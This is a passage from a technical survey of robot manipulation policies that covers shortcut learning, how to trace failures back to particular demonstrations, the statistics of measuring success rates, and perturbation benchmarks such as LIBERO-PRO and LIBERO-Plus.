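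Newer policies fail differently from older ones, by making too little use of their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much policies copy their past actions by training a small network to predict each action from the one before. They divided the network's error on human demonstrations by its error on the policy's own rollouts, so a ratio above 1 means that the policy copies itself more than people do. Older policies that output a single best action scored above 1. Diffusion policies, which are newer and generate actions from noise much as flow matching does, scored far below 1.

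Longer action chunks reduce the problem of shortcuts in the history but do not remove it. In *BPP* (2026), Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit code, which requires it to remember how many buttons it has pressed. They trained a classifier to predict that count from the policy's features. The classifier's error was 7.2 times as high on the policy's own rollouts as on human recordings when the policy had learned to predict chunks of 10 actions, and 2.9 times as high when it had learned chunks of 50.

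Sobol Mark and colleagues then trained the policy's image encoder to predict the correct count directly. Accuracy on new human recordings rose, but on the policy's own rollouts it fell from 86 to 18 percent, and success at the task fell from 56 to 19 percent. They conclude that the recordings cover too few of the histories a robot produces when it makes mistakes. Most leading policies avoid the problem by using only the current observation, which leaves them with no memory of what they have done.

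Driving policies still show the 2019 effect. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that adding information about the car's own motion lowered scores on a simulated benchmark from 54.9 to 53.6 for a behavior-cloned planner and from 61.3 to 54.8 for a behavior-cloned transformer. When the first planner was trained with closed-loop reinforcement learning, the same information raised its score from 78.8 to 90.4, so the information was useful, but imitating recordings didn't teach the planners how to use it.

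### How merged datasets create shortcuts

Open X-Embodiment combines many smaller datasets from different laboratories into a collection of over a million robot episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in simulation. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection from the spoon task.

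Merging datasets from different laboratories can create a shortcut that none of the datasets contains on its own. Suppose one laboratory films a robot from the left as it picks up soup, and another films a robot from the right as it picks up milk. The camera angle and the object never change within either dataset, so they aren't correlated there. In the merged data, the camera angle predicts the object perfectly, so the policy can ignore the instruction.

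Xing and colleagues measure the link between a relevant factor u (the object) and an irrelevant one v (the angle) by their normalised mutual information. This is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no objects and no angles, and in which the factors vary independently, it equals

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

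where C adds up the entropies of both factors within both datasets. With one object and one angle each, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common objects and four angles in each dataset, C is 8 bits and the value falls to one third. But variety only dilutes the link. The angle still reveals which laboratory made the recording, and therefore which four objects are possible. To remove that clue, the datasets have to overlap.

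In simulation, more variety within each dataset and smaller differences between the two datasets generally reduced the shortcut. This was true even of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, which had already been trained on a lot of robot data. In one exception, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle. Success on new combinations fell to zero in the model they tested, because each angle identified a single task.

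They also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, with two objects that each appeared from only one angle, and then tested it with the angles swapped. People scored how strongly the policy followed the angle instead of the instruction:

| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped angles |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one angle each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, recorded from both angles | 0 | 75% |
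| Plus generated images of each scene from the other angle | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked best, even though the first two still appeared from only one angle each. Part of the gain may come from having more recordings, but the generated images also helped, and they needed no new recordings. In a separate test on the real arm, digitally swapping objects between scenes cut the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25.

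Other remedies change the training method. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to predict features of future images that stay the same when the scene's appearance changes. The policy succeeded in 69.1 percent of runs on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark for robustness to visual changes, 11.4 points above the best alternative. One can't tell from such a gain which shortcut a particular policy uses. Xing and colleagues couldn't identify which shortcuts were used by policies trained on the full collection either.

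### Tracing failures to demonstrations

Data attribution estimates which demonstrations caused a policy's behaviour. The direct method would be to remove each demonstration in turn, retrain the policy, and measure its success rate. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of each removal without the repeated retraining.

They first run the policy m times and give each rollout τ a return R of +1 for success or −1 for failure. Next, they take every action a′ that the robot chose in situation s′ and every recorded pair (s, a), and estimate how a little more training weight on the recorded pair would change the probability of the robot's action:

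$$\psi = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^\top K^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a)$$

The last factor shows how the loss ℓ on the recorded pair changes with the network's weights θ. The matrix K describes the curvature of the whole training loss (its Hessian) and converts that into the shift in the weights that the extra emphasis would cause. The first factor shows how this shift affects the robot's action. This is an influence function. The score of a demonstration ξ adds up these effects and counts those on failed rollouts negatively:

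$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau} \frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} \psi$$

T is the number of steps in a rollout. If a demonstration's total effect, divided by T, is 2 on a successful rollout and 5 on a failed one, its score is (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5. The engineers then remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add new ones with high scores, and retrain. Retraining is essential because the scores are approximations and ignore how demonstrations interact.

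One test involved a shortcut. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. In the training data, horizontal pulls occurred more often with a white background. When the background was white and a book lay on top, the policy often pulled horizontally anyway, and the upper book fell. The policy succeeded in 11 of 25 runs. After Agia and colleagues used the scores to rebalance the data, the retrained policy succeeded in 21 of 25.

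Attribution worked here because the scored rollouts included scenes where the background was misleading. If every white background had come with a book that needed a horizontal pull, the shortcut would have produced successes, and the demonstrations that taught it would have scored well. Attribution can therefore find the source of a shortcut only after someone has tested the policy in scenes where the shortcut fails.

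Filters that judge demonstrations by their neatness take less compute than attribution, but they can select the wrong ones. In another test, the robot could slide a bin under a shelf or lift it there, and a change in the bin's weight distribution made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. Selecting demonstrations by attribution raised success to between 84 and 88 percent, but with filters that preferred consistent movements, the policy still slid the bin. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) similarly found that scores computed only from actions missed structural errors in demonstrations, and that filtering by those scores didn't improve the policy.

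CUPID used 25 rollouts per real task and 100 per simulated one, and scoring the full dataset took about as much computing as training the policy, which is a lot for a large VLA. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compressed the calculation for π0 on 50 simulated tasks, cutting it from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. On six real tasks, π0 succeeded in 68 percent of 150 trials with the best-scoring two thirds of the data, compared with 60 percent with all of it and 50 percent with a random two thirds. The 8-point gain over the full data could be due to chance. In simulation, removing the tenth of the data that scored worst for π0 also raised the average success of π0.5 from 41 to 53 percent, so the problem was at least partly in the data rather than specific to one network.

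Two demonstrations with equal scores may help with the same situation, making one redundant. *TUCO* (2026), by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, therefore also accounts for which rollouts each demonstration supports, and favours demonstrations that add something new. For each of three tasks, the team used it to choose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations, which they combined with 10 real ones. Over 120 real trials, the resulting policies succeeded 86 percent of the time, against 73 percent with CUPID's choice and 26 percent with either a random half or the full set. Zhu and colleagues tested the gains over the random half and the full set for statistical significance, but not the gain over CUPID.

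### From a data audit to hypotheses

A data audit shows which shortcuts are available, and tests of the policy have to show which ones it uses. The audit also can't cover pretraining data that the engineers don't have. For the data they do have, they can proceed as follows:

1. List what should determine the action, such as the can's position and the instruction. Then list everything else the network receives, including other objects, the background, the camera angle, the arm's own position and any past images.
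2. Check how these vary together, both within each source of data and after merging. Train a small classifier to guess the instruction from the first image. Its average error on held-out recordings, as log loss in bits, gives an approximate upper limit for H(ℓ|v), and a value near zero means that the policy could ignore the instruction.
3. For each strong link, write down the wrong rule it permits and a scene in which the right and wrong rules lead to different movements. Predict both movements before running the test. "If the policy has learned the spot, the gripper will close 20 centimetres left of the can" is specific enough.
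4. Test first the links that are most likely to break in use and would do the most harm.
5. If the wrong prediction comes true, use attribution on those rollouts to find the demonstrations responsible. Retrain without them, or with new recordings that break the link, and repeat the test. Also retrain a policy after removing the same number of demonstrations at random, to check that the choice of demonstrations made the difference.

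## Measuring how often a policy succeeds

Someone who removes the worst demonstrations and retrains a policy needs to know whether the new policy succeeds more often than the old one. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number of trials at 10 to 60 per setting. The number is low because a person has to reset the scene after each trial. With so few trials, the worse policy can succeed more often by chance.

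### Setting up the trials

Testers have to define success before the first trial, because anyone who has just watched a near miss will be tempted to count it. A criterion like "the soup is in the basket" is too vague, since it doesn't settle whether a trial counts if the can ends up balanced on the rim or the arm knocks over the milk on the way.

The definition of success also needs a time limit. In the Toyota Research Institute study *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, every policy turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. An operator decided when to end each real rollout, whereas the simulator stopped at a fixed time. When the researchers cut the real rollouts off at the simulator's time limit, the real success rate was about as low as the simulated one.

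Counting only successes gives a policy that drops the can just short of the basket the same score as one that never moves. The Toyota team therefore also gave partial credit. For each task they listed milestones as yes-or-no questions, and a rollout's score was the share of milestones it reached. If the milestones for the soup are to grasp the can, lift it, carry it over the basket and release it inside, a rollout that lifts the can but drops it before reaching the basket scores 0.5.

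People make mistakes when filling out such sheets. A second group rechecked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 real rollouts. They disagreed with the first group about success in 2.3 percent of cases and about individual questions in 6.3 percent.

The tester then chooses the starting scenes by stating a range, such as any position of the can within a 30-by-40-centimetre area, and drawing positions at random before running any trials, because someone who places the can by hand during the trials may drift towards positions where the policy does well. The success rate applies only to the stated range, and a wider range usually lowers it. The Toyota team made their tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50 percent, because two policies that both nearly always succeed are hard to tell apart.

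Every policy in a comparison should face the same scenes, and the policies should run in random order. If one policy runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in the light could decide the result. The Toyota team grouped the real trials into bundles, in which every policy ran once from the same starting scene, in random order. To restore the scene between runs, the operator looked at the live camera image overlaid on a picture of the target scene and moved the objects until the two matched.

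The operator also didn't know which policy was running. Blinding matters in robotics because the same person resets the objects, decides when to end each rollout and fills out the score sheet.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the policy puts the soup in the basket in 18 of 20 trials. The observed rate is 90 percent, but a policy with a lower or higher true rate could have produced the same count. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that fit k successes reasonably well. Its two ends solve

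$$\Pr(X \ge k \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \le k \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

where X is the number of successes in the same number of trials. For 18 out of 20 the ends are about 68 and 99 percent. A policy that really succeeds 68 percent of the time would do this well or better in one test out of 40. If testers always compute the interval this way, it will contain the true rate in at least 95 percent of their tests.

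| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 94% |

Running ten times as many trials makes the interval about a third as wide. Even with 20 successes out of 20, the lower end of the interval is 83 percent, so tests of this size can't come close to proving the very low failure rates that a safety argument may need.

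The calculation assumes that the trials are independent draws from the stated range of scenes. The interval applies only to the trained network that was tested, because training again with different random numbers produces a different policy with its own success rate.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. For a test with a fixed number of trials n per policy, a standard approximation is

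$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equally good policies to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, so it detects a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. For true rates of 90 and 80 percent, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 trials for each policy. Distinguishing 90 from 85 percent takes about 680 trials each, while fewer than 40 each are usually enough to distinguish 80 from 50 percent.

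Checking whether two policies' confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether the policies differ, though many engineers use it. If one policy succeeds in 180 of 200 trials and another in 160 of 200, the intervals run from 85.0 to 94 percent and from 74 to 85.3 percent, so they overlap slightly. Yet a direct test of the difference shows that two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large less than 1 percent of the time.

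Comparing several policies, or testing them on several tasks, raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. Three policies allow three pairwise comparisons, and the Toyota team kept the total risk on each task at 5 percent by applying a stricter threshold to each comparison (the Bonferroni correction). They didn't adjust for the number of tasks. With 16 tasks and no real differences, the chance of finding at least one false difference could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 percent.

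### What the Toyota study found

The Toyota researchers tested whether training one policy on many tasks makes it better at each of them. They trained a multitask policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, covering more than 500 of their own tasks as well as public data. They then fine-tuned copies of it on individual tasks and compared each copy with a policy trained only on the same task. For each policy and condition, they ran 50 rollouts of each real task and normally 200 of each simulated task. The published data cover 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

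Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned multitask policies beat the single-task ones both in simulation and in reality. Of 16 simulated tasks included in the multitask training, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better on 3 under ordinary conditions and on 10 under distribution shift. This suggests that broad training mainly makes a policy more robust, though the test could also have missed smaller gains. When success rates are around 50 percent, the test reliably detects only gaps of about 14 points or more with 200 rollouts per policy, and about 26 points or more with 50.

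Fine-tuning made a large difference. Without it, the multitask policy did about as well as the single-task policies in simulation but worse under ordinary conditions in the real world. After the evaluation, the researchers found that they had scaled the training data incorrectly, which may have lowered this policy's performance.

The clearest gains came on long tasks that were new to the multitask policy. On one of these, setting a breakfast table, the single-task policy never succeeded. A multitask policy fine-tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations did significantly better than the single-task policy trained on all of them. In simulation, fine-tuned policies needed less than 30 percent of the data to match policies trained from scratch.

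Testers should watch the rollouts as well as count successes, because the success rate alone doesn't show how a policy fails. In one test, the fine-tuned policy turned a simulated cup upside down in only 33.5 percent of trials, well below the single-task policy's rate. In 89 of the 200 rollouts, the robot never left its starting position, which is a very different fault from a clumsy grasp. Strangely, the robot did not freeze like this under distribution shift.

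### Stopping early

Checking the results of a comparison repeatedly and stopping as soon as they are significant increases the risk of finding a false difference. Stopping early saves effort if one policy is obviously better after 30 trials of each instead of 200, but random variation can produce a significant result at any check. If two policies are equally good and an engineer applies an ordinary 5 percent test at up to five evenly spaced points, the risk of a false difference rises to about 14 percent. With ten checks it is about 19 percent. Adding trials to a test that narrowly missed significance causes the same problem, which statisticians call p-hacking.

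A sequential test allows for these checks in advance. In STEP, a sequential test by Snyder and colleagues, the tester first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the tester applies a rule computed in advance to the two success counts and the number of pairs so far. The rule determines whether to declare the new policy better, declare the old one better or continue. These rules keep the risk of a false difference, added up over all the checks, below the chosen limit whatever the policies' true success rates are. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a decision. STEP needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, and its advantage was largest when the policies' success rates were close.

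STEP handles only success or failure. N-SCORE, a method that Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe, also works with partial credit. It keeps a running total that starts at 1 and changes after every pair of trials:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl[1 + \xi_{n-1}\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr]$$

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy in the nth pair, each between 0 and 1. The total works like the money of a gambler who bets on the new policy in every round, and ξ is the share of that money at stake. N-SCORE can adjust ξ between 0 and 1 before each round, using only the results of earlier rounds.

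If the new policy is no better than the old one, the gambler can't expect to gain. A theorem shows that the money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The tester can therefore check after every pair and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent risk of being wrong.

With ξ fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, the total grows by half whenever the new policy succeeds and the old one fails. Eight such pairs in a row bring it to 25.6, which is enough to stop. The total halves when only the old policy succeeds and doesn't change when both succeed or both fail. Partial credit can break some of these ties. If both policies fail, but the new one scores 0.75 and the old one 0.25, the total grows by a quarter.

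Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to existing results from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated rollouts. They report that it needed up to 70 percent fewer rollouts than fixed-size tests and up to 50 percent fewer than the best sequential tests that record only success or failure. A sequential test saves the most rollouts when the difference between policies is large enough to show early. The saving over success-or-failure tests also depends on partial scores separating the policies faster than success counts do. If the policies are almost equal, the tester may run every planned rollout without reaching a conclusion.

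The test with partial credit also measures something different from the success rate, since a policy can get further on average without finishing more often. If only finished tasks are useful, the tester should compare success rates, even though that takes longer.

### Automated and shared test stations

Another way to get more trials is to reduce the human work each one takes. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoEval* that the original evaluation of OpenVLA took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of human work. They built robot stations that run trials around the clock, and they let other laboratories submit policies over the internet.

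A station replaces the human evaluator with two trained networks. The first is a vision-language model that detects whether a trial succeeded. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 1,000 images of successful and failed outcomes to answer questions such as whether the drawer is open. The second is another robot policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations to reset the scene after a trial. Other software keeps the arm inside a safe area, restarts failed motors and alerts a person if an object falls out of reach.

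The three stations cover five tasks, including one with cloth. In 24 hours, a station can run 500 trials and needs human help about three times. Setting one up for a new task takes less than five hours. Zhou and colleagues report that the results closely match those of human evaluators.

The automatic judge can still distort the result. Suppose it misses 5 percent of the successes and counts 5 percent of the failures as successes. A policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time would then appear to succeed 86 percent of the time, and more trials would only narrow the interval around 86 percent. A tester can estimate and correct this error by having people score a random sample of the recordings. The reset policy also needs checking, because it determines where the objects start.

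*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, still relies on people but standardises the test conditions. It fixes the positions of robots, cameras and lamps, and uses an image overlay like Toyota's to restore each starting scene. Three people score every trial without knowing which policy produced it. The benchmark has 18 real tasks, six on each of three types of two-armed robot, with ten trials per task. A policy can complete all 180 trials in about three and a half hours. Another 42 tasks run in simulation, with 50 trials each per training run. To catch policies tuned to the published scenes, the organisers also test submissions on hidden ones.

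The scores below are from 3 July 2026, when Chen and colleagues had tested 30 policies in simulation and ten on real robots:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.8% | not tested |
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| X-VLA | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| Human experts, by remote control | 76.0% | 100% |

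Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scores highest in simulation, and π0.5 scores highest on real robots. π0.5 succeeded about nine times in ten on LIBERO, but a success rate means little unless the reader knows which tasks were tested. RoboDojo's tasks include plugging in a charger, packing a backpack and repeating a sequence that another arm has just shown.

The human experts show that the robots are physically capable of the tasks. But the experts are a demanding standard, because the real-robot operators each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training demonstrations.

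The real-robot ranking is also uncertain. The 12.8 percent for π0.5 is 23 successes in 180 trials, which gives a confidence interval of about 8 to 19 percent. InternVLA-A1, in second place, had 13 successes, and the difference between the two is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level in a simple test. Chen and colleagues ran the whole evaluation three times for three of the policies, and the overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. But these repeats used the same starting scenes, so they give little evidence of how the policies would do in new ones.

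Partial credit changes some of the rankings. On the simulated memory tasks, the policy X-WAM scores higher than EventVLA (6.3 against 4.9 out of 100) but has a slightly lower success rate. Neither the score nor the success rate measures how safely a robot moves. The policy DM0 sent such unstable commands to the real robots that people had to watch it closely or intervene.

### Simulators as test beds

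A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but its results are useful only if they predict what happens on a real robot. The evidence that they do is mixed. For its *X2Real Technical Report*, the company X Square Robot (2026) adjusted a simulator until the simulated arms followed recorded commands to within millimetres of the real ones. It reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data. NVIDIA says that policy rankings on its own simulated benchmark correlate strongly with those on RoboArena, which uses real robots.

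RoboDojo's simulated and real-robot results agree less well. InternVLA-A1 came second of ten on the real robots, but eighth among the same ten in simulation. Chen and colleagues point out that the real and simulated tasks are different, so the mismatch can't be attributed to the simulator alone.

Simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If every policy succeeds 20 percentage points more often in simulation than in reality, the correlation can still be perfect. A simulator that ranks policies well can help engineers choose between them, but estimating how often a policy will succeed requires real trials.

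Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two. They run a small number n of trials in reality and repeat each one in simulation, with the same object in the same place. Then they run a much larger number N in simulation only. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real average score is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)$$

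where f is a simulated score and Y a real one. The first term is the average over the many simulated trials, and the second uses the pairs to correct it. If the simulated average is 0.70, and the real scores are on average 0.10 below their simulated partners, the estimate is 0.60. An interval calculated from both parts remains valid however bad the simulator is, because a bad simulator only makes the correction less certain and the interval wider.

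Whether the method saves real trials depends on how much the differences Y − f vary. With plenty of simulated trials, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from these differences. Their variance is

$$\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\,\sigma_f$$

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores and the σ's are their standard deviations. The simulation helps only if this is less than σ_Y², the variance of the real scores alone. If the real and simulated scores vary equally, ρ has to be above 0.5.

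Badithela and colleagues tested the method with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made 3D models of them from single photographs. Each test used 60 pairs of real and simulated evaluations, with partial credit and 90 percent confidence intervals. For a policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated evaluations reduced the average interval width from 0.187 to 0.16. Achieving the same precision without the simulator would have taken over 25 percent more real data, though other ways of calculating this figure give somewhat lower results. For a fine-tuned π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the figure was just over 20 percent. The gain had levelled off by about 500 extra simulations, because more simulation can't reduce the uncertainty in the 60 pairs.

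In a further test, they left out one of π0's four starting positions, which was hard in both simulation and reality. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had correctly identified the hard position, but it couldn't predict which of the remaining trials would fail. Simulation may therefore help least when a policy already works well and the tester is looking for rare, subtle failures.

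For the interval to be valid, the paired trials and the extra simulations must also come from the same range of scenes. Badithela and colleagues had too few real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the extra objects from an online collection and removed those unlike anything in the real set. The guarantee therefore covers their result only approximately.

### Learned world models as test beds

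Building a physics simulation of a new kitchen takes a lot of work, and cloth and liquids remain hard to simulate. A world model avoids much of this by learning to generate the camera images that should follow from the current ones and the policy's next actions. The policy responds to the generated images with new actions, and so on until the task ends. A person or another model then judges from the generated video whether the policy succeeded. Unlike the perception surrogates used in proofs, a world model comes with no guarantee that its images cover everything the real camera could show.

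Google DeepMind tried this with its Gemini Robotics policies and Veo, its video generator, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team compared the generated outcomes with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. They report that the world model accurately predicted how the versions compared, including in scenes with new objects or backgrounds. That is good evidence for using it to choose between versions, but the predicted success rates could be wrong even if the ranking is correct.

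Badithela and colleagues warn that world models also hallucinate. A generated video might show the can rising with the gripper although the fingers never closed around it, a kind of mistake that physics simulators mostly avoid. The paired method works with any source of predictions, so it could correct for such mistakes on average, but only if someone also runs the real trials. Badithela and colleagues leave testing it with world models to future work.

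### Why low error on recordings is not enough

The easiest test to run is an open-loop test, which compares the policy's predicted actions with recorded ones and needs neither a robot nor a simulator. But it can't show whether the policy would recover from its own mistakes. In de Haan and colleagues' driving example, the network with the lower prediction error needed more interventions.

The error measure itself can also favour the worse policy. For example, half the operators carried the can to the left of a bowl (−1) and half to the right (+1). A policy that predicts the average, 0, hits the bowl but has a squared error of 1 on every recording. A policy that picks a side at random avoids the bowl but has an average squared error of 2, because its error is 0 when it picks the operator's side and 4 when it doesn't.

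Averaging over time hides other faults. If a rollout has 500 steps and the policy closes the gripper five steps too late, its gripper command is wrong in only 1 percent of the steps. At 50 steps per second, the delay is a tenth of a second, which may be long enough for the arm to start lifting without the can.

Zhou and colleagues compared prediction error with human-run trials on real robots. They found that prediction error was a less reliable guide to a policy's performance than AutoEval's automated trials. Open-loop tests can still catch programming errors. If a policy predicts badly even on recordings from its own training data, the engineer should check the camera order and the units of the actions before running it on a robot.

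## Testing what a policy depends on by changing the scene or the instruction

In a perturbation test, the tester changes one feature of the scene, the robot or the instruction, keeps everything else the same, and measures how the policy's behaviour changes. This can distinguish a policy that looks for the can from one that reaches for the place where the can usually is.

### How to run a perturbation test

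The tester starts with a hypothesis that predicts a movement, such as "the policy moves the arm to where the can stood in training". They run the policy from a set of ordinary starting scenes, then from the same scenes with the can 20 centimetres further right. The basket, lighting, cameras, instruction and the arm's starting position stay the same. Policies like π0.5 build each action chunk from random noise, so in simulation the tester should also use the same random numbers in both versions. On a real robot, the tester needs to run each version repeatedly.

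To measure how far the gripper follows the can, the tester compares where it closes in the two versions. If the can moves by the vector d and the average closing point moves by g, a simple measure is

$$r = \frac{g \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

The ratio r is 1 if the gripper follows the can all the way and 0 if it goes to the old spot. If the can is moved 20 centimetres and the point where the gripper closes moves only 2 centimetres in the same direction, r is 0.1, which supports the hypothesis. A value near 1 with a low success rate would mean that the policy finds the can but can't pick it up there.

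Some changes call for a different movement and others don't, which affects how to read the result:

| Change | Should the arm move differently? | Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the object | Yes | The gripper closes at the old place | The policy relies on a remembered position |
| Move the camera | No | The task fails | The policy depends on the view from the training camera |
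| Start the arm elsewhere | Yes, at first | The arm makes its usual movement and ends up off target | The policy repeats a movement without correcting it |
| Change the lighting | No | The task fails | The policy depends on colour or brightness |
| Name another object in the scene | Yes | The arm goes to the usual object | The policy ignores the name |

A failure tells the tester little if the change has made the task impossible, for example by putting the can out of reach.

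### Results on altered LIBERO tasks

LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from slight differences in where the objects start. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on versions with larger changes, running 50 episodes per task. They report that existing models succeed more than 90 percent of the time on the standard tasks, but that success rates nearly collapse when the objects' starting positions change. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once an object was moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, and for π0.5 at roughly 0.4. On the suite that varies the goal, π0.5 still succeeded in 38 percent of episodes with changed positions, while the other two never did.

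They also describe single rollouts in which a model was meant to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. These cases show that the movement didn't depend on seeing the bottle. They are weaker evidence that the model can't recognise a bottle, because people demonstrating a task rarely show what to do when the object is missing.

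*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change: object layout, camera, the arm's starting position, instruction, lighting, background and image noise. Moving the camera lowered success by about 62 percentage points on average, and changing the arm's starting position lowered it by about 60. New backgrounds lowered it by only about 23 points. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60 percent of episodes with a second camera on the wrist and in 17 percent without one.

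The two benchmarks give very different results when object positions change. π0 succeeded in 70 percent of episodes with a changed layout in LIBERO-Plus, but never with changed positions on the LIBERO-PRO goal suite. One reason is that some layout changes in LIBERO-Plus only add other objects to the scene. Several models performed well with the added objects but much worse when the target moved.

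Later models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *One View, One Action*, describe a model called OVOA-VLA, which they built from π0.5. The same arm movement has different coordinates when measured from the robot's base and from each camera, and most VLAs learn only the first set. OVOA-VLA learns to predict the movement in every camera's coordinates as well. The scores below include results that Liu and colleagues obtained by running π0 and π0.5 themselves:

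| Model | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | All LIBERO-Plus tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 15.6% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 17.2% | 17.9% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 69.6% |
| π0.5 | 92.6% | 66.2% | 67.2% | 77.4% |
| OVOA-VLA | 98.7% | 75.4% | 88.4% | 88.1% |

On a real arm, a smaller version of OVOA-VLA succeeded in 58 percent of 60 rollouts with a moved camera or a changed starting position, compared with 28 percent for π0.5. The changes still lowered its success rate, which was 77.5 percent under ordinary conditions.

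These scores are little help in predicting how a policy handles faults in the robot itself. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), Cui, Wang and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed eleven features of the hardware, each at five levels of severity. They tested nine models over 881,500 simulated episodes. Across the eight models they could run on all four suites, success fell from 93.2 percent on the standard tasks to 76.7 percent at the middle level and 50.9 percent at the highest. (Their conclusion puts all nine models at 93 to 98 percent on the standard tasks, but their results include 91.9 for π0, 84.5 for MolmoAct and 83.8 for NORA.) To make sure the tasks were still possible, they checked that at least one tested model, or a controller given information about the fault, could solve each condition.

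Some of the faults don't change the camera images. For instance, if the calibration between camera and arm is off, a command to move straight ahead takes the gripper slightly sideways. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a copy that had also trained on the varied scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Averaged over the five levels, the copy did much better than the original when the camera moved (79 against 59 percent), a kind of change its extra training had included. It did no better when the commands were rotated (66 against 67 percent), which the extra training had not covered.

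Another model, X-VLA, showed the opposite pattern, a difference that a single robustness score would hide. It succeeded in 97 percent of episodes with rotated commands and in 30 percent with a moved camera. X-VLA outputs the position the gripper should reach, while many other models output a step from the gripper's current position. Cui and colleagues suggest that outputting a target position lets X-VLA keep correcting the remaining error.

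### Memorised movements or misread images

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models recall action sequences and layouts from training instead of working out the movement from the camera images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disagree, at least about moved cameras. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, they argue that the part of the model that chooses actions still works, but a new viewpoint distorts the visual features it receives.

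To test this, they froze π0.5 and added one small correction to the features F that its image encoder produces:

$$\hat F = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

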